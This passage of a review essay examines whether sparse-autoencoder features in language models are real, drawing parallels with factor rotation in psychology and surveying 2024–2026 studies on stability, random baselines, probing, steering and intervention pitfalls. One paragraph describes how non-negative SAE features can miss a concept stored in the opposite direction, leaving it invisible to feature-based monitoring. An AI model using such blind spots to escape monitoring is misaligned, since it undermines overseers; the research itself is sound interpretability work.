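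"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" (2025) compares eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from each SAE into the next smaller one. Adding a feature usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, because it supplied information the smaller SAE was missing. One such feature represented the phrase "make sure". In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 features fell below this threshold. Adding a feature above the threshold usually made the reconstruction worse because it duplicated information already in the smaller SAE, so these features had to replace their counterparts instead.

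The larger SAEs were more complete, but their features were not atomic. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". An SAE with nine can have one feature for each combination, so it needs only one active feature per input instead of two. If the two original directions are perpendicular and have length one, the total strength also drops from 2 to 1.41. Sparsity therefore favours "blue square" even if the network handles colour and shape separately, just as minimizing the number of nonzero loadings favoured a story-problem ability over an arithmetical one.

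Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" resembles Thurstone's second-order factor analysis, but it analyses the features' directions instead of the correlations among their scores. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found left out much of the features. Splitting a feature also doesn't show that the network builds it from those parts.

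Psychologists could use parallel analysis to decide when to stop extracting factors, but an SAE's reconstruction error offers no such stopping point. In Leask and colleagues' series, the error fell with every doubling in size, by 18% at the first and 6% at the last. Nobody knows the ideal number of features for a real layer. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), an SAE with too few features misses concepts or merges several into one feature, while one with too many has some features that never become active or several that represent the same concept.

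Song and colleagues measured this on artificial data. When an SAE had 160 features for 80 true directions, its features matched the true directions with a score of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each run could choose a different one of several near-copies. With 80 features for 800 true directions, the scores were 0.75 against the truth and 0.60 between runs. Disagreement between runs can therefore mean either too many features or too few. In real networks, adding features has no consistent effect on stability. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Leask and colleagues doubt that any single size is right, and advise researchers to try several and keep what works for the task.

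### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to change how the SAE enforces sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of k at once.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
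| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The most stable type of sparse autoencoder reconstructs worst. JumpReLU offers the best compromise. At the same explained variance of 0.902, it has a third as many unstable features as TopK, although it uses 93 features per token instead of 80. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried weighting the reconstruction error so that directions with little variance counted for more, which made features more stable but reconstruction much worse.

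Stability across training runs is useful evidence that features are real only if the method could have failed to produce it. An SAE with strong enough constraints could be consistent and wrong, as quartimax was in Browne's box trials. This also applies to methods that build in agreement. One, by Luke Marks and colleagues, trains two SAEs together and pushes their features to match. Another, by Thomas Fel and colleagues, ties each feature to typical examples from the data. Such constraints can make the features unique in the way that Anderson and Rubin's arbitrary conditions made the loadings unique.

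Gerasimov and colleagues' own remedy keeps the runs independent. They pool the features of several SAEs, drop near-duplicates, estimate how often each remaining feature reappears, and start a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent ones. After brief further training on about two million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. On a standard set of tests, its features were slightly easier to describe (0.850 against 0.818) and slightly worse for changing one property of the model's behaviour without disturbing others (0.090 against 0.107). The method requires several training runs, and some features drifted back towards instability during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

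A pool of stable features still leaves the unstable region without a description. Bhalla and colleagues suggest interpreting groups of features instead. Similar directions are a poor guide to which features belong together, because features that tile opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. They therefore fit an Ising model, originally devised for magnets, to the record of which features are active on each token. The model gives each pair of features a number, positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for how common each feature is and for the influence of the other features. Strong numbers of either sign indicate a group, because features in the same group can exclude each other, as those for Monday and Thursday do when they rarely occur on the same token. Without any labels, the procedure recovered groups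 for temperature, colour and political leaning in Llama 3.1 8B, along with one nobody had looked for that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They call the procedure a workaround, because a feature that takes part in several concepts blurs the boundaries between groups.

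## 2024–2026: testing whether SAE features are real

A feature that reappears in every training run could still be a product of the method. Researchers have therefore run experiments, including some that psychologists could not run, to test whether the old objections to rotated factors also apply to SAE features.

### What networks allow that minds do not

Unlike psychologists, people who study neural networks can record every activation exactly and know every weight, so they can calculate how a small change in any activation would affect the output. They can easily retrain a small network or use an untrained one as a control, whereas psychologists can't test an adult who has never learned anything. Network researchers can also change one direction in the activations for one input, leave everything else alone and compare the outputs. Gray, by contrast, had to infer the axes of human personality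 from the effects of drugs on whole brain systems in animals.

None of these tools picks out the axes. The weights determine the effect of every direction, including directions that mix two concepts, so a researcher still has to specify what would make one direction more real than those near it.

### Features from untrained networks

Armstrong and Soelberg named nine factors in random numbers. A similar check for SAEs is to look for features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then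 described 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, a language model read passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether the marks fell where the feature was active. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1.

In the largest model Heap and colleagues studied, the scores for random weights overlapped with those for trained weights. In the smallest models, the gap was wider and the trained weights scored higher. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random input vector every time it occurred. The descriptions then did hardly better than guessing.

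This last control is the closest match to Armstrong and Soelberg's random ratings, so the scoring method does not find meaning in pure noise. The networks with random weights still received real text. A random network gives the same word the same input vector every time, and its layers keep many words distinguishable. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for a particular word, and the description "active on this word" is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned in training.

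Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, features responded to more distinct tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, features mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network learned the concept in the description, but the experiment also doesn't show that SAEs find only word detectors in trained networks. The untrained network could serve as a baseline that a feature has to beat, as random data did in Horn's parallel analysis.

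### Random directions in a trained network

One can also keep the trained network and randomize part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had decoder directions frozen at their random starting values, and the second had a frozen random encoder. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

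The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. With 160 active features per token, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. A language model's descriptions of their features were 88% accurate, compared with 90%. They did as well as ordinary SAEs at editing facts. In that test, the researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and the model should then place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

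Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The results for the completely frozen SAEs support a weaker conclusion. These SAEs explained only 58% and 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on editing, where ordinary SAEs scored about 0.73. The near-tie with ordinary SAEs depends on the soft-frozen SAEs, whose directions are not really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the 0.8 minimum leaves plenty of room for learning.

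In one test, Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single feature that best predicted a concept, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. With 225 active features per token, frozen-decoder and ordinary SAEs both reached 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will track almost any concept, so finding one that does is weak evidence that the network represents the concept that way.

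The soft-frozen version came from the observation that, during ordinary SAE training, the reconstruction error levels off while the directions are still close to where they started. This may help explain why features change between training runs, because directions that move only a little from different random starts will end up different.

### The choice of text

Reyburn and Taylor argued that a psychologist's choice of tests determines which factors show simple structure. For an SAE, the corresponding choice is the text the network reads while the researcher records its activations. This text matters partly because SAEs learn common features first. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some active thousands of times more often than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered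 43% of the true directions, and the other three types recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequently active.

This was a hard test, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap more than directions at the same ratio would in a large model. The explained variance of 71% was also a warning sign, since the activations contained no noise and the true directions could have explained all the variance. The bias towards frequent features still fits what happens in real models. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

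Changing the training text changes which features are frequent. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens, all from medical questions and answers. With the same number of features, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than those in Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on general text. The medical SAEs had features for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis, among others. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that researchers should train SAEs on narrow domains instead of building ever larger general ones.

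The specialized SAEs had an advantage, because the general ones had to cover every subject with the same number of features. For the old objection, it matters more whether the medical SAEs add finer detail to the general SAEs' features or replace them with different ones. If they replace them, the same activation on the same medical sentence breaks down into different concepts depending on the rest of the SAE's training data. Comparing explained variance can't distinguish these cases, but a researcher could look for the general SAE's medical features in the medical one.

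A 2024 study by Connor Kissane and colleagues suggests that the effect can go beyond added detail. Earlier work had identified a single direction in chat models that controls whether they refuse a request. SAEs trained on general text needed many hard-to-interpret features to rebuild this direction, while SAEs trained on conversations needed fewer and clearer ones. The same network's representation of refusal therefore looked different depending on the SAE's training data.

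### SAE features against simple probes

Factors gain some support if they help with a task that wasn't used to choose them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs this way on 113 data sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. A probe is a small classifier that answers the question from a language model's activations. The researchers' SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the activations directly, including logistic regression.

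To make the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would help a practitioner who tries them all, picks the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new examples. With plenty of training data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets and do slightly worse on average than without SAEs. The researchers then made the task harder, with as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, or wrong labels. SAEs should have helped most in these conditions if their features matched the concepts, but they did not improve results on average.

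In a separate test on examples that differed in kind from the training data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect whether a text mentions a living room. A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on the same scale as before. It scored 0.64 on French translations, because it activated on the English phrase but not on the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", had suggested a concept independent of language.

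The result also depended on the type of ordinary probe used for comparison. In 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one data set when the probes could use all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues had first used only the last token, and their SAE probes did better on 2.2% of data sets. That figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use all the tokens, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too, through a method that learns which tokens matter.

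A negative result on this task is weaker evidence than it seems. An SAE computes its feature strengths from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack. Similarly, a psychologist's full set of factors predicts equally well on any axes. An SAE can have an advantage only if its axes match the concept better, and logistic regression is already good at finding the right direction. Kantamneni and colleagues say that even the network's true features might give only a mild advantage.

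Other results favour SAEs. In the same study, one SAE feature for ungrammatical text did much better than logistic regression on sentences that were probably mislabelled in the data set. Jack Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE probes using every feature and every token outperformed competing probes on several safety-related data sets, although the competing probes used only one token. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued the same year that SAEs are more useful for discovering new concepts than for detecting ones the researcher already has in mind. Probing tasks do not measure discovery, because the researcher supplies the concept.

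SAE features may also be better suited to steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. In 2025 Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found that features that respond to a concept in the input rarely produce it in the output. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering worked two to three times better and was competitive with methods that need labelled examples.

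### Features that match and never fire

Researchers usually check an SAE against known concepts by comparing directions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, also checked whether the matching feature is active when the concept is present. Bal trained a tiny network to store 32 artificial concepts in eight dimensions, and it kept 22 of them. Bal then trained a TopK SAE with 128 features and k = 4. The SAE recovered all 22 by Bal's standard, an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But two of the matching features stayed at zero on all 500 inputs that contained their concept, despite cosine similarities above 0.999.

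The network had stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned one feature for each such line. A feature's strength can't be negative, so each feature responded to one concept of its pair and ignored the other. In factor analysis a reversed sign is harmless, since a person can have a negative score. In an SAE it can hide a concept from anyone who monitors the features. Bal could still produce the missing concept by setting the feature's strength to a negative number by hand, so the direction worked for steering but not for detection.

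Bal's abstract reports a much higher failure rate of up to 77% among features that pass the 0.90 standard, but that figure counts all 22 best matches from a worse SAE with k = 13, whether they passed or not. Seventeen of the 22 never became active, and only one of those 17 had passed. In a later run, 3 of the 18 features that passed were inactive. Bal also audited a public SAE for GPT-2 with 83 hand-written concepts. Seven passed a looser standard, and one of the seven never became active. These samples are too small to give a rate for real models, but the problem is easy to check for.

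### Predicting what an intervention will do

Researchers usually choose features by how strongly they are associated with a behaviour, then intervene on them to change it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked whether the strength of that association predicts the effect of intervening, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the SAE feature with the strongest statistical link to the task barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

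They prove that observation alone can't determine the effect of an intervention. In a simplified version of their argument, two activations, h₁ and h₂, are equal on every input, and the output might be computed from either one. Both possibilities fit every observation, and regressing the output on h₁ gives a slope of 1 in either case. But adding 1 to h₁ alone changes the output by 1 if the output is computed from h₁, and by 0 if it is computed from h₂. In general, if an edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never naturally vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, even with more inputs of the same kind.

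The weights do settle the question. Write h for the activations and F(h) for the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer. For a small edit Δ,

F(h + Δ) − F(h) ≈ Δ · ∇F(h)

where ∇F(h), the gradient, lists how fast the output changes with each activation. A computer can calculate it in one backward pass through the network. Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models. When they removed single features, the gradient predicted correctly whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of the cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe were right in 17–35%.

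The probes were at a disadvantage, because they read only the last token and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. This explains the size of the errors less well. For the features that Guo and colleagues selected, pushing along a direction typically had only 3–5% of the effect that the probe's slope implied. The gradient was quite accurate for pushes up to the largest strength that a feature had naturally reached, but at five times that strength it was badly off for most features.

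### How an intervention on one direction can mislead

A gradient exists for every direction, so it measures what a direction does but doesn't show that the network uses that direction as a unit. Suppose a network stores verbal and arithmetical ability along separate axes, and later layers use one for word problems and the other for sums. Pushing the activations one unit along the diagonal between the axes raises both abilities by 0.71 every time. A researcher who saw this could reasonably announce a feature for general ability, although no part of the network uses one. This may be why even random directions did moderately well in the editing test, where the researchers could combine many features to make the direction they needed.

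An intervention can also make the network use something that it normally ignores. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this illusion in 2023. Let the activations be (x, 0), where x depends on the input. Later layers ignore the first number and read only the second, which is always 0, so the output doesn't depend on x. Now take the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). If a researcher replaces the part of the activations along this direction with the part from another input, whose value is y, the activations become

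(x + (y − x)/2, (y − x)/2)

The output now changes with y, although x controlled nothing before the intervention. This makes it look as if the researcher has found the direction through which x controls the output. The network never produces activations like the edited ones. Guo and colleagues' theorem concerns the same kind of edit. Using the true gradient wouldn't expose the mistake here, because the edit really does change the output.

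An intervention can also make a component look less important than it is, because later parts of a language model sometimes compensate when an earlier part is switched off. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience of the opposite error, in which a brain region looks more important than it is. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird soon sings again. The sudden silencing disrupted the song by disturbing other regions that depend on the silenced one.

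Removing a feature from a network together with its suspected substitutes could help show whether the feature is unused or has a backup. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on mice that had to hold a planned movement in memory. When the experimenters briefly silenced the planning area on one side of the brain, activity there recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover by the end of the delay. Each side could apparently hold the plan and restore the other.

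### Features of the activations or features of the network

Some researchers doubt that networks are made of features at all. In 2024 Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind distinguished the well-supported claim that networks store some concepts as directions from the "strong feature hypothesis", that a network's activations break down entirely into separate, meaningful directions. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description can be true and useful even if no part of the program contains such a rule. A search for the "queen" feature would then fail or return a direction that only correlates with the behaviour. Thomson had made a similar point about general intelligence, which in his model described the test scores without being a thing in the mind.

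In 2025 Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq objected that a method applied only to activations will find features of the activations, which need not be the features the network uses in its computation. Activations inherit structure from the input, whether or not later layers use it. Heap and colleagues' random networks are an extreme case, since they compute nothing useful but still pass on the sparse structure of language.

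The objection is weaker for a trained network, because training adjusts the early layers so that the later ones can use their activations. The structure of the activations is therefore some evidence about the computation. Researchers can also train SAEs to preserve the network's output instead of its activations. When Dan Braun and colleagues did this in 2024, the SAEs needed fewer features to explain the same share of the network's performance. This makes the features more relevant to the output, although several different sets of features might still preserve it equally well.

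In a more radical response, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues tried in 2025 to split a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. On small artificial networks whose workings the researchers knew, the method recovered roughly the right components. Later versions test the components more directly by randomly removing those that an input supposedly doesn't need and checking that the output stays the same.

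The rotation problem comes back here in another form. Take a layer that passes on verbal and arithmetical ability unchanged. Write v and a for the directions of the two abilities, and g and l for the directions of general ability and of the leaning towards words or numbers, all with length one. Then

vvᵀ + aaᵀ = ggᵀ + llᵀ

so the weights alone can't say which pair of components the layer contains. The rule of using few components does choose between them. If most inputs involve only words or only numbers, v and a win, because each input needs just one of them, while g and l would both be needed every time. If most inputs vary in general ability alone or in leaning alone, g and l win. The answer again depends on the inputs that the researcher chose. A layer that also contains a ReLU leaves less freedom, as it did for the units in an earlier section.

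Hu and colleagues conclude from such cases that researchers should treat the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a subspace, as a hypothesis that later evidence can overturn. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues' features, which changed from run to run while the region containing them did not, as a case where the region may be the better unit. Hu and colleagues also distinguish evidence that a component matters from evidence about what it does. To show what a component does, a researcher has to state what operation it performs and predict which later quantities should change when the component is altered and which should not.

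If the network has separate verbal and arithmetical axes, removing the verbal direction should spoil word problems and leave sums intact, while removing the general direction should damage both. Someone who believed the network had a general-ability axis instead would have to name an output that depends on the general direction but not on the leaning towards verbal or arithmetical ability. If the network had outputs of both kinds, the experiment would favour neither pair of axes.
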